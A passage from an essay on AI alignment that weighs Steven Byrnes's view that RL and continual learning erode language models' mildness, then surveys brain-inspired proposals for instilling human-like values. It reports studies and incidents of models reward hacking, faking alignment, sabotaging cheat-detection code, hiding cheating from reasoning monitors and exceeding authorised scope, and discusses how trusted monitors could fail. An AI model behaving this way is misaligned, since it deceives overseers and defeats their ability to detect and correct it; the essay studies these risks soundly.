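Several groups have tested whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it use the old ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They gave each model many attempts at a problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

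1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Allowing that many attempts measures what a model can do at all, rather than what it usually does on a single attempt.

The RL-trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the original version of one model solved about 9% more of the problems than the RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. The researchers also checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in an easier benchmark. Each model had solved 25 of these problems. The original model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of its 25, and the RL-trained model on 23.

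RL can raise a model's average success rate while making some problems unsolvable for it. Suppose a model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 1%, and RL changes these rates to 90% and zero. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from about 96% to 50%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes that such losses can occur because RL samples only a few attempts at each problem, so it can settle on a wrong approach before a rare correct one turns up.

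Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, think Yue and colleagues drew too strong a conclusion. In a typical set-up, the model tries each problem eight times per round of training. If one of those attempts succeeds, the model would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts without further training on it. More training on that problem therefore cannot raise the 256-attempt score and can only make the model's answers more alike, which lowers the score on other problems. In their own experiment, fifteen more passes through the training problems raised the single-attempt score from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered the 256-attempt score from 75.2% to 70.6%.

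The overall decline could therefore hide real gains. Chen and colleagues tracked the problems that the original model had failed 256 times and found that a noticeable fraction became solvable early in training, although more problems became unsolvable than solvable. When they trained only on problems with no successes so far, the 256-attempt score rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. This is good evidence that RL can extend what a model does in practice, but weaker evidence that it creates wholly new abilities, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

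Byrnes makes a similar point about an Nvidia paper from 2025, which reported that prolonged RL enabled models to solve problems the original models could never solve. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of completing the proof is 10⁻²⁰, so nobody would ever see it succeed. If RL raises the rate to 95% per step, that chance becomes 36%, even though the model hasn't learned any new steps.

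Other work suggests that RL depends on a model already having some ability at a task. Ordinary RL learns nothing from a problem that the model never solves, because there is no success to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives this as the reason RL tends to stay within a model's existing range, and claims that a suitable sequence of problems can take it further. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites experiments in which RL helped most on tasks just at the edge of what a model could already do. It also cites an experiment in which RL improved a model that had previously stopped improving, after researchers trained it on more text containing particular habits of reasoning.

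Most of these experiments support Byrnes's view that RL selects and combines what a model has already learned by imitation. However, they used small open models, while AI companies train much larger ones with unpublished methods. Byrnes is also unsure how far to trust the numbers from Yue and colleagues. The same paper found that a model can acquire new patterns of reasoning by copying a stronger model. This makes it harder to separate the contributions of imitation and RL, because a model can now imitate text that another model learned to write through RL, though Byrnes counts such copying as RL.

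Whether the individual steps are new matters less for safety, because a model that can reliably complete twenty familiar steps in a row can carry out a harmful plan that it would previously have failed to complete. *RL in Name Only* argues that the usual way of applying RL to language models hardly needs RL methods, partly because the "situation" the model faces is just the text it has written so far. But even if this training does little more than teach the model to repeat whatever succeeded, it will also teach the model to repeat successful cheating.

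### Whether the mildness survives more RL

Byrnes does not expect pretraining to keep models mild forever. According to *Foom & Doom 2*, a pretrained model behaves nicely most of the time. Nearly all of this niceness would last if circumstances changed, but a little would turn into betrayal given the opportunity. The model can also be grumpy or incoherent. Training on people's ratings removes most of the grumpiness and incoherence, but it cannot distinguish lasting niceness from the treacherous kind, because the two look the same to raters. RL on checkable tasks then rewards success by any means, which Byrnes expects to favour treachery.

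Byrnes suggests thinking of this as an exchange rate between competence and trustworthiness, since developers make a model more competent at the expense of making it less trustworthy. They can reduce the loss of trustworthiness by fixing tasks that a model can pass by cheating, and perhaps by using other AIs as supervisors. He does not know whether they could ever avoid the loss entirely.

Two experiments from 2025 show part of this happening. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then gave it RL on tasks where the cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways nobody had rewarded. It pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users, and in 12% of trials tried to sabotage code that would have helped researchers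 detect cheating. Training on ratings then made it behave well in ordinary conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model that learned to make software tests pass without doing the work. It often wrote this intention plainly in its reasoning. When the researchers penalised such statements, the model learned to leave them out and went on cheating. Byrnes predicts a similar result when brain-like agents are punished.

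When researchers in the Anthropic experiment told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still learned to cheat, but it mostly did not become malicious in other ways. The model may have learned from human text what sort of person cheats, and become more like that person unless it had an innocent explanation for cheating. If so, imitation helped to spread the bad behaviour but also gave the researchers a way to contain it. An agent that had not learned human habits might not respond to an innocent explanation at all.

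Commercial models provide less controlled evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tests. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. This behavior looks much more like that of the RL systems in Byrnes's argument than like that of a person who has lost his temper. But OpenAI had assigned these agents to hack, so the incident is better evidence of how well they respect limits than of how they would behave in an ordinary job.

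Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorised. This counts against the claim that language models stay mild as they become more capable, but it also shows that the company could detect the problem before release and was willing to act on it. Such tests would not expose an agent of the kind Byrnes fears, because it would behave well during them.

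Anthropic rates the risk from Claude Opus 5.5, which it launched in September, as "low", but it is judging its own product. The rating could reflect good safeguards or limited abilities as much as good motives, so it does not settle whether the mildness has survived. None of these cases isolates the effect of RL, since companies change many things between models. But together with the experiments, they make it hard to argue that pretraining protects a model's character whatever developers do afterwards. Byrnes finds the trend worrying because he believes RL still contributes so little, and if a small amount has already caused this much trouble, more should cause more.

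### The dilemma

Someone might accept all this and still prefer language models, because cheating on tests is far less serious than killing everyone. Byrnes replies that language models will never become superintelligent if they remain imitators, and that if developers change them enough to make them superintelligent, they will lose what made them mild.

The 2023 essay *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* makes an earlier version of this argument. It says developers could make language models a thousand times larger without risking a takeover, but such models would never found new sciences by themselves. It treats the inability to take over and the inability to found new sciences as the same limit, so removing one would remove the other. The essay imagines a researcher who has correctly concluded that current models are safe. The researcher then finds a small design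 change that makes a model much more capable, still thinks of it as just a language model, and never notices that the reasons for thinking it safe no longer apply.

One commenter on that essay proposed a middle course between the two options. A model no smarter than a person could still transform research if it ran a hundred times faster and cost little. It might also have to do all its difficult planning in written text, which people could read, because the computation behind each word is too shallow for plotting. The commenter gave this about a 15% chance of holding for AI that can automate research, while another thought the chance was much higher. A third agreed that a model would be far easier to control if its written reasoning faithfully reflected its actual reasoning, but said that AI developers were not on course to achieve this. The OpenAI experiment described above supports that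 doubt, because it produced a model that cheated without writing down its intention.

Byrnes acknowledges that his side of the dilemma also has a gap, because a language model might cause a catastrophe without being superintelligent. He leans towards thinking that future language models could not wipe out humanity, but he is more confident that they could not invent technology centuries ahead of ours. In an early 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, Byrnes said he did not want to discourage anyone from working on language model safety.

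### How far language models can go

Byrnes used to say that language models would "plateau". He told Shapira that this was the wrong word, because chess programs have not plateaued either but will never run a company. He now says language models will never have some abilities of the human brain, and that they struggle more the further they get from anything in their training text. When Shapira pressed him, he admitted that what they can already do would probably have surprised him.

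The strongest test of this view has come from mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very difficult problems maintained by the research institute Epoch AI. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of an earlier version. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version and went on to solve the one problem that no AI had yet solved, after which Epoch declared the benchmark saturated. These problems had known answers, but on 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts of new mathematics by an unreleased model, including claimed results about the Riemann zeta function and a special case of the Hodge conjecture.

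Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Those proofs are almost certainly correct for the statements as written in Lean, but people still have to confirm that each statement matches the manuscript's claim and judge whether the result is important. OpenAI says that results without a formal proof could contain errors. The verified results are enough to rule out the simplest form of scepticism, that language models can only repeat mathematics somebody has already done.

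It does less damage to Byrnes's actual claim. He expects models to perform best where they have human work to imitate and answers that a computer can check, and mathematics has both. In a discussion before the October release, he said that mathematicians who know the background can quickly understand a machine-made result, such as a recent one on the unit distance conjecture in geometry. They don't have to spend years learning a new body of ideas. By contrast, human mathematicians took about two centuries to get from the beginnings of modern number theory to its present frontier, and they had to invent most of the concepts on the way.

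Byrnes therefore imagines a more demanding test, in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years sealed in a simulated world. Humans invented writing, science and industry with no outside help. Byrnes thinks today's language models would not do the same, because they would have no reliable way to accumulate what they learned.

A language model with fixed settings could store everything it learns in notes. Byrnes compares this to having a series of intelligent adults try to invent linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, a century before it existed. Each person gets one hour and can leave notes for the next. Linear algebra consists of dozens of connected concepts, and a newcomer needs much longer than an hour to understand them well enough to add another. However good the notes become, nobody reaches the point where the previous person stopped.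 Byrnes thinks the model is in a similar position when it has to work with a large body of ideas absent from its training.

The comparison is not exact, because a language model can read a textbook in seconds and begins with far more knowledge than any of the people in the relay. Experiments are needed to show how much new material a model can master from notes alone, and the answer may change from one model to the next. Byrnes also admits that he finds it hard to turn his view into predictions about what future models will fail to do. This makes the first half of his dilemma difficult to refute, but it also means that each new success should reduce our confidence in it somewhat, and that the remaining failures support it less than they would if he had predicted them.

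### Whether a good character could survive continual learning

The second half of the dilemma concerns a model that can pass the sealed-box test. Such a model would have to change its own settings as it learned, so it would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If it kept whatever seemed right at the time, Byrnes expects errors to build up until the process went wrong. He thinks correcting them must ultimately depend on whether the ideas work. The model would then be learning from the consequences of its actions, with the same pressure towards ruthlessness as any other powerful RL system. After enough centuries in the box, almost everything it knew would come from this process rather than from human text.

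Several readers thought Byrnes had moved too quickly from learning to ruthlessness in his argument. One asked why a model could not imitate the way humans learn from consequences, including their social instincts, since a scientist who wants her theory to work also doesn't want to poison her colleagues. Byrnes replied that a model can imitate a person before they have studied a subject and after a month of study without being able to imitate the change between the two. He thinks a model given the diaries of a thousand people learning an existing branch of mathematics would pick up the mathematics and even the usual misunderstandings, but not the ability to invent a new branch.

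Another reader put the chance of success above 50%. On this view, developers first train a model to have a good character with particular values, and keep reinforcing that character while the model learns. Scientists and entrepreneurs can be very effective without doing anything terrible, partly because most useful work is not dangerous and partly because they have principles about dangerous work. A second argument for optimism is that people often pursue a limited goal, such as finishing an experiment, and notice if success starts to conflict with what they care about. Noticing this keeps the habits they learn along the way in check. This reader was less confident about superintelligence than about AGI, but thought the argument might hold even for superintelligence.

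Byrnes asked in reply where the data for the later learning would come from. He thinks people who work on language models tend to assume that somebody will solve continual learning, without considering how, and so overlook the objective that would have to guide it. This is a fair challenge, but it does not prove that good character must disappear. Old training text can become a tiny share of what a model has learned while the values learned from it still influence which new lessons the model learns. Similarly, a sixty-year-old learned most of what she knows after childhood, but she may still have the character she had at ten.

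Byrnes could reply that her social drives have rewarded her for decency throughout those fifty years. A language model has no such drives, so repeated character training would have to replace them. Such training usually depends on a person or another AI judging what the model does, so the model may learn to satisfy the judge, as in the earlier problem. The disagreement therefore depends on whether character training can keep working as the model gets better at predicting its judges. The Anthropic experiment is discouraging, since ratings improved the model's conversation more than its conduct as an agent. But that model had already learned to cheat before the ratings began. Nobody has yet tested the more hopeful order, with good character first and open-ended learning afterwards, on anything like the scale Byrnes has in mind.

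### Whether safety methods carry over

Even if language models do not lead directly to superintelligence, work on making them safe might help with whatever does. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research who works on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned, expects most of the techniques he thinks about to carry over. Commenting on *Foom & Doom 2*, he argued that MuZero-like systems and language models are both products of machine learning, and that developers would probably move gradually from language models to MuZero-like systems by using language models as components. He agreed that the two can be very different to align, but thought that training on human feedback, methods for inspecting a model's internals, and methods for controlling an untrusted model would transfer straightforwardly.

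Training on human feedback is the weakest of these examples. In a language model, it only has to select among behaviours learned in pretraining, and developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model from changing much. If they train too hard against a fixed model of human ratings, the language model may start to produce nonsense that scores well, such as the word "bean" over and over. This failure is harmless and obvious. In a brain-like agent, RL would have to build all the behaviour from scratch, so developers could not limit RL in this way without leaving the agent incompetent. Byrnes fears that such an agent would find a clever and dangerous way to get a high score.

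Control methods have a better chance, because they do not depend on the AI meaning well. One common idea is for a weaker, trusted AI to check a sample of a stronger one's decisions. Byrnes objects that this works poorly if the stronger AI keeps learning. Suppose it has spent six months building a company. A supervisor that checks one decision in a thousand will not understand it without knowing what the AI has learned, and acquiring that knowledge could take almost as much work as repeating the project. Learning the AI's new ideas might also change the supervisor's motives, if those ideas were what changed the stronger AI's. This objection limits Greenblatt's claim but does not defeat it, because it is less serious for decisions that a supervisor can recognise as dangerous without much background, such as copying the AI to an outside computer.

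His suggestion that the transition will be gradual matters more. If developers build mixed systems, with a language model inside a planning agent that learns from experience, people will have some time to find out which methods still work. These systems might also keep some human habits. Byrnes expects a sharper break, for reasons that depend on how quickly brain-like AI would improve once it worked.

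### Why Byrnes answers "No"

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that people should not try to build AGI from language models, even though he expects brain-like AGI to be dangerous. He does not think it is possible. If it is, he expects the resulting AGIs to invent the more dangerous brain-like kind themselves. He also thinks developers could probably succeed only by removing what keeps today's models from being badly misaligned. RL would determine more of the models' behaviour, and continual learning would change them as they worked.

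Byrnes doubts whether language models can reach AGI, but that is no reason to avoid them. It means that choosing them does not prevent brain-like AGI, because somebody else can still build it. One could still hold the common view that language models are an ordinary technology which people should develop for its benefits. Byrnes's response to that view is "Ehh, maybe", because he isn't certain that they will fall short of AGI.

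Byrnes's prediction about what AGIs would invent depends on how wisely they would act. One reader pointed out that helpful language models could also work on making the next kind of AI safe. Byrnes replied that capable humans could be doing this now and almost none of them are. He guesses that perhaps a thousand times more money and effort goes into making RL agents powerful than into making them safe, and sees no reason why the proportions would change if language models did the research. His reply underrates a company's ability to assign a million copies of a model to safety work that few people want to do, if it is willing to pay for the computing. But the same companies would still be deciding whether to pay, under the same competitive pressure.

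Byrnes considers the removal of the safeguards his most important reason, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports it better than his other reasons. RL has already produced models that cheat and exceed their instructions, although no experiment has yet shown that the decline must end in ruthlessness. Byrnes usually stays out of arguments about pausing AI development, but he has said that if he had to choose, he would favour pausing language models too.

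## The argument that brain-like designs would make human values easier to build in

Humans are the best evidence that a general intelligence can care about others. Parents get up at night for a crying baby, people give blood to strangers, and most of us would feel awful about cheating a friend even if we were sure of getting away with it. This concern for others came from a genome, a childhood and a brain that learns, without anyone supplying a mathematical definition of human welfare. So at least one process turns a learning system into something that cares about people, and it has worked billions of times. Supporters of brain-like AI conclude that researchers should learn how this process works and copy it.

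Turner and Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, made this case in *Humans Provide an Untapped Wealth of Evidence About Alignment* (2022). They complained that the field reasoned about hypothetical agents while neglecting real ones. Byrnes agrees with much of this. He expects brain-like AI to be ruthless by default, but in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he reasons that a sufficiently human-like AGI can probably bring about a good future if people can, and that if people can't, we are in trouble whatever we build.

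People who accept the argument disagree about which part of the process makes humans care about others. Byrnes thinks it is mainly the innate social drives. Turner, Pope and the AI researcher Jacob Cannell put more weight on learning and upbringing. Mineault and colleagues, along with several other neuroscientists, would also copy the brain's architecture and its representations, the internal patterns that stand for things in the world. A project that copied the wrong part could produce an AI that understands people well but does not care what happens to them.

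### Copying the innate drives

Byrnes traces every human desire, even the desire for justice, directly or indirectly to the brain's reward function. He has guessed that the social drives would take dozens to hundreds of lines of code. If so, a small team could conceivably find all the drives. Marblestone, writing in Asterisk, calls Byrnes's account of the learning and steering subsystems a "remarkable synthesis" of the neuroscience literature.

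The rule "feel bad when a friend suffers" is short but hard to program, because the programmer has to specify which of the computer's internal patterns represent "friend" and "suffers". The same problem arises with genes. If the cortex learns everything from scratch, the cells that come to represent a friend's disappointment differ from person to person, so genes can't specify them in advance. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) and sketches how the brain might solve it.

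Suppose Ana hears that her friend Ben has lost his job. On Byrnes's account, her brainstem has innate detectors for faces, voices, gaits and soft touch. Each time one fired, her brain learned a little more about which patterns in the cortex accompany a person's presence. Her steering subsystem can now use those patterns alone to detect that she is thinking about a person, even though Ben is not in the room.

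Her steering subsystem also has direct access to her feelings, because it helps produce them. Over the years it has learned which cortical patterns go with being upset. Thinking about Ben being upset activates some of the same patterns, so Ana briefly and faintly feels upset herself. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. When this happens while she is thinking about someone she regards as a friend, the steering subsystem issues negative reward, and Ana wants Ben to feel better.

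Byrnes calls this Sympathy Reward. The same circuit produces Approval Reward, which is behind pride and rule-following, when the other person's feelings are about Ana herself. The effect reverses for enemies, so "Schadenfreude Reward" makes an enemy's suffering pleasant and "Provocation Reward" makes picking a fight attractive. The circuit and its effects are hypothetical, and Byrnes says that many other social drives, such as play, loneliness and the wish to be feared, probably have circuits of their own.

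Psychopathy, in which people lack concern for others but can still be intelligent, fits the hypothesis well. Byrnes thinks innate drives vary in strength from person to person and that this explains much of the variation in personality. A psychopath would then be someone in whom a few of these drives are nearly absent. The fit is imperfect because brain-imaging studies have reported differences in psychopaths' prefrontal cortex and amygdala, regions Byrnes assigns to the learning subsystem. But a cortex that had learned from unusual rewards for decades would also look unusual, so it is unclear from the scans whether the drives or the cortex differed first.

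To put the drives into a machine, programmers would first have to find or create its concepts of human emotions. They could give the AI emotions of its own and copy the brain's method, or they could let it watch a lot of video and then find and label the concepts it has formed inside it. Byrnes leans towards the second method. The AI could learn sympathy from the videos, but it would have to talk to real people to learn about approval, because the people in the videos are not thinking about it. Programmers, unlike a teenager's parents, could choose whose approval it finds rewarding.

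Programmers could also try to leave out spite by fixing the friend-or-enemy setting at "friend". Byrnes thinks this may be a good idea, but warns that if the AI recognises emotions in others by briefly simulating them, an AI that cannot feel spite may fail to notice it in people. He suggests keeping spite very low, or perhaps allowing it only during training.

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, suggests a related inspiration for AI alignment in his statement for the workshop report by Fellous and colleagues. Humans made use of animals' social instincts when they domesticated them. Breeders changed animals' innate drives without understanding them, by choosing which animals reproduced. Developers could likewise try many reward functions and keep the ones that produced friendly AIs. However, a capable AI might work out what the developers want and pretend to be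 friendly, which a wolf cub could not do.

### Whether human drives would work in a machine

Sympathy alone would be a poor motive for a powerful AI, which might drug people to make them happy. In people, Approval Reward counteracts this by leading them to respect what others want. He therefore wants both drives, in the right proportion.

He argues that a suitable proportion probably exists. Sympathy Reward overwhelms every other motive if it is strong enough and does nothing if it is weak enough, so some strength in between should have a useful effect without overwhelming the other motives. He concedes that this argument is not conclusive. For example, if sympathy began to affect the AI's behaviour at a strength of 3 but began to override people's wishes at 2, no setting would work. Developers would have to test whether a useful range exists, and they might have to do so on a system that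 is already dangerous.

The AI also has to apply its sympathy to the right things. People's detectors for other humans reliably respond to family members and not to bacteria, but people disagree about flies, and many have learned not to see a rival group as fully human. Byrnes thinks this is partly motivated, because noticing someone's suffering is unpleasant and shutting the person out can feel better. An AI could make the opposite mistake and spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes would tune the AI's detectors specifically to people and rely on people's concern for animals to protect animals.

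#### Great power

Many ordinary people have behaved appallingly once nobody could stop them. Byrnes debates with himself whether an AI with human drives would do the same. He is scrupulous about honesty, and when he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed. A much cleverer AI could make plans in which getting caught was inconceivable, so if imagining being caught is what keeps Byrnes honest, the AI would have nothing to keep it honest.

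On the other side, Byrnes notices that he worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person would hardly mind, yet annoying people by openly disagreeing with them barely bothers him when he is confident that he is right. He concludes that pride in being honest matters more to him than the risk of exposure. People can also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character without scheming to brainwash that figure. Byrnes also cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for thirty years and, in his view, stayed fairly sane and humble.

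He ends up thinking that some motives of this kind would survive an extreme imbalance of power, though only in certain set-ups. The evidence for this is thin. It is largely one man's introspection, and he describes himself as more neurotic than most. History provides little evidence either, because even absolute rulers needed soldiers and tax collectors and could be poisoned, so nobody has seen how human drives change in an agent that needs no one.

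#### Copying and self-editing

People cannot turn down their consciences at will or copy themselves, but Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, warns that AGI agents could easily replicate their minds and rapidly modify them. Any "factory settings" for good behaviour could then disappear, either gradually as the agent learned more or because it chose to remove them. Approval Reward seems particularly vulnerable, because an AI that wanted the approval of those it admired might seek it from copies of itself that already agreed with it.

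Byrnes thinks the drives would be stable if they worked at all, though he admits that he has not considered this very carefully. An AI that is proud of its honesty has a reason to refuse an edit that would make it dishonest. This protects better against one large change than against many small ones. Byrnes imagines an AI that wants to maximise pleasure but also to follow society's norms. It might slowly shift the norms, without intending to, until they permitted what it wanted. He replies that an AI with enough foresight would notice the pattern and object to it, as long as it cared about its effect on human culture.

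Byrnes has not solved the problem that training can fit an AI's motives to the reward too closely or too loosely. New technology may create situations where the developers' labels for honest behaviour no longer match what they meant. But if the AI stops learning from the labels, its growing understanding of the world may change what the old lessons mean to it. Byrnes tentatively prefers to let the AI keep learning, and points out that humanity is in the same position with or without AI.

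#### How an AI might come to value honesty

Byrnes's notes describe two ways for someone to become a proud wine connoisseur. Bob may take up wine because people he admires think it is impressive. Or he may love the taste, come to admire other people who love it, and feel proud to be one of them. An AI that learned honesty in the first way would want approval, which it would get whenever it seemed honest. Seeming honest is also easier to learn than being honest, because listeners react at once. Byrnes therefore prefers to start from a desire. An AI that hated being confused and loved to understand things might come to admire clear and truthful people and take pride in resembling them.

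He believes he acquired his own scruples this way, and admits he may like the idea because it is familiar. He says he would never have thought of such a convoluted arrangement without the human example. His current plan is an AGI with the temperament of a disagreeable, truth-seeking nerd. It would study how to protect the world from rogue superintelligence and tell people what it found, rather than act on its own. He writes that he hates the plan and expects it to fail, but that every alternative he knows seems worse.

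Byrnes wants AI to have a temperament that only some people have. He does not yet know how genes and experience produce it, but he hopes to learn more from research on personality. His argument is therefore much less optimistic than the version in which human-like AI is safe because humans are mostly nice.

### Raising an AI instead of writing its values

Pope and Turner think human values depend less on the details of the innate reward function. In *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), they agree with Byrnes that most of the cortex learns from scratch and that genes therefore cannot specify a concept such as justice. They propose that the genome supplies fairly crude rewards and that values develop from them during a person's life.

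Pope and Turner give the example of a baby who tastes juice. As with Turner's tidying robot, reward strengthens what came just before it, so the baby becomes more likely to reach for a pouch of juice that it can see. As its world model improves, the same disposition starts to influence plans, so the child walks to the kitchen for juice that is out of sight. They call such a disposition a shard. An adult has many shards, each active only in some situations, and they compete or bargain over what to do. Someone may have one shard that favours another drink and one that favours getting home to her children.

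If this is right, developers need rewards and experiences that lead an AI to form roughly the right shards before it becomes powerful, rather than a reward function that captures human values exactly. The theory also gives some reason to expect the values to last, since a shard of concern for people will steer the AI away from plans to remove that concern. But if the AI can edit itself, whichever shard is active at the time has an advantage. A person in a bar who wants another drink cannot delete her concern for her children, whereas such an AI might be able to delete a value that conflicts with the active shard.

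Psychopathy is difficult to explain for anyone who thinks human values come mostly from upbringing. Essi Viding and colleagues compared identical twins with non-identical twins in *Evidence for Substantial Genetic Risk for Psychopathy in 7-Year-Olds* (2005). They attributed about two-thirds of the difference between extremely callous, unemotional children and other children to genes, and found no sign that the twins' shared home had an effect. Pope and Turner can reply that their theory includes innate rewards, which may be unusual in these children. That reply brings them closer to Byrnes, because it means the details of the rewards matter.

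The twin study does not show that upbringing is unimportant. Nearly all the children it compared had families, playmates and years of dependence on adults, so it could not measure the effect of growing up without them. An AI would have none of these unless somebody provided them. Even with a reward function copied perfectly from a kind person, an AI that had learned everything from videos in a few weeks might turn out strange.

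Cannell's essay *LOVE in a Simbox Is All You Need* (2022) proposes raising brain-like agents in simulated worlds whose inhabitants know nothing about computers. The agents would not realise they were in a simulation or know how to escape from it. Researchers could run many such worlds, see which designs produced altruistic agents, and develop those designs further. "LOVE" stands for learning other's values or empowerment. An altruistic agent would try to promote what others value or, if it could not tell what that was, to increase their power to shape their own futures. Cannell thinks upbringing would not be enough without innate circuits to direct the agent's attention towards others in the first place.

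The simulation would help with the problem of concealment, because an agent that does not know it is being tested has no reason to perform for the researchers. They could even make one agent an absolute ruler, with neighbours who could never punish it, and see how it behaved. This would test what power does to an agent more directly than any other proposal in this debate.

A good result would still apply only to an agent with, say, a medieval understanding of the world. To be useful in the real world, the agent would have to learn about computers, its own code and the fact that its whole life had been an experiment. Those discoveries are the most likely to change its behaviour, and they would come after the test. Researchers also could not train the agents on ordinary human text, which is full of references to computers, so they would need agents that became intelligent without it. And if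 the agents had feelings, the experiment might be cruel. Shihab Shamma, in another statement in the workshop report, expects future AI systems to have human-like emotions and thinks it will be ethically difficult to turn them off.

Minai also favours a staged upbringing, though without the secrecy. He compares today's practice of training a powerful language model and then correcting it to civilising an adult who was raised by wolves but already has vast knowledge. Children learn values in stages, each suited to what they can do at the time. A child who learns to avoid tantrums is likely to become a more responsible adult, and a puppy has to be house-trained early. Minai would teach ethics to an AI from the beginning, and give it a brain-like design so that people and AIs could understand each other.

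He does not claim that this would solve the problem. He expects no better behaviour from AGI than from well-behaved humans and trained animals. He calls this "bounded alignment", meaning behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. That is a high standard for one person, but if "almost always" means 99.99% of the time, a system that makes a million decisions a day will make a hundred unacceptable ones, and one of them might be impossible to undo.

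### Copying representations and architecture

Mineault and colleagues evaluate seven proposals in their roadmap, mainly for feasibility. Most of the proposals would copy something other than motives. The table adds a judgement of how far each would supply human motives if it succeeded.

| Proposal | What researchers would take from the brain | Would it supply human motives? |
|---|---|---|
| Models of sensory systems | Reliable perception | No |
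| Embodied digital twins | Patterns of brain activity and behaviour | Partly, by imitating the recorded subject |
| Biophysically detailed models | Wiring and cell physiology | Yes, if complete enough |
| Better cognitive architectures | Structured models of how people reason | Only if someone adds them |
| Fine-tuning on brain data | Internal representations | Unclear |
| Inferring the brain's loss functions | What the brain's learning tries to achieve | Yes, this is the aim |
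| Interpretability | Methods for studying neural networks | No, but it might reveal bad ones |

Mineault and colleagues think none of the proposals is sufficient by itself. They think detailed biophysical simulation is probably many years away and would use computing very inefficiently. More abstract models need less computing but might omit whatever makes the brain robust. Some of the proposals with the greatest potential are infeasible today for lack of tools and data. They also call for better theories of when and why brain-inspired methods improve safety.

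Limited brain data is a serious obstacle. According to Mineault and colleagues, the number of neurons that researchers can record doubles every 5.2 years with electrical methods and every 1.6 years with imaging. The computing used for AI doubles every six to ten months. If those rates held for five years, electrical recording would roughly double and imaging would grow about ninefold, while AI computing would grow 64-fold to 1,000-fold. Minai admires the programme but calls it rather ambitious. He thinks some of the methods are becoming feasible for fruit flies but would be prohibitively difficult for humans or even rodents.

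In *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025) argue that language models and similar systems lack three things that matter in the brain: actions, a structure that builds complex ideas from simpler parts, and a memory for particular events. A language model can write "This avocado is soft" without ever having squeezed one. The researchers propose an architecture with a world model made of several levels and separate networks that choose actions and send each choice to the world model before acting. They expect such a system to generate fewer falsehoods, because it could reject predictions that violate basic physics, and to be easier to interpret. They also hope it would gain a sense of agency and responsibility.

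The weakest part of the argument is the hope that a sense of agency would make a system responsible, because a burglar can have a sense of agency and still choose to steal. A learned world model joined to networks that choose actions is much of what Byrnes means by a brain-like agent. Such a system might be easier to inspect than a language model, but it would also be better at carrying out plans, and no one could tell from the architecture which plans it would prefer.

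Psychopaths pose the same problem for every proposal to copy human representations, since they can know what the word "cruel" means without caring whether they are cruel. Human-like representations may well still be useful. Byrnes's method needs an AI with recognisable concepts of human emotions, and any instruction to avoid harm is safer if the AI's concept of harm covers roughly the same cases as ours. But the representations only make it easier to say what the AI should care about, and something else has to make it care.

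### What the experiments have measured

The best-established results concern vision. An image-recognition network may identify a photograph correctly, then fail when someone alters the pixels so slightly that people can barely see the change. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness to Image Perturbations*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) replaced the first stage of standard networks with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex. Like the cells there, the model's units responded to edges at particular angles and were somewhat noisy. On a combined test of deliberate attacks and ordinary image corruption, the new networks did 18% better than the originals and 3% better than the best existing defences.

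Li and colleagues used recordings more directly in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (2019). They showed natural images to mice and recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex. Then they trained a network to classify images, penalising it when its internal representations differed from those of the mice. This made the network more accurate on noisy images and on images deliberately altered to cause errors.

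Both experiments measured robustness, which matters for safety if an AI's reward depends on a network that recognises, for example, whether people are happy. An agent could exploit the network's mistakes to get an easy reward, and a more robust network would leave it fewer to exploit. Neither experiment could show whether a system cared about people, because the networks only labelled pictures.

Brain recordings have also changed how language models perform. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, used two sets of fMRI scans, which track blood flow as a sign of brain activity. Eight people had read a chapter of a Harry Potter book, and six had read eleven stories from a radio programme. Merlin and Toneva took three small language models and trained them on the same text with two goals:

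total loss = 0.1 × (error in predicting words) + 10 × (brain-alignment loss)

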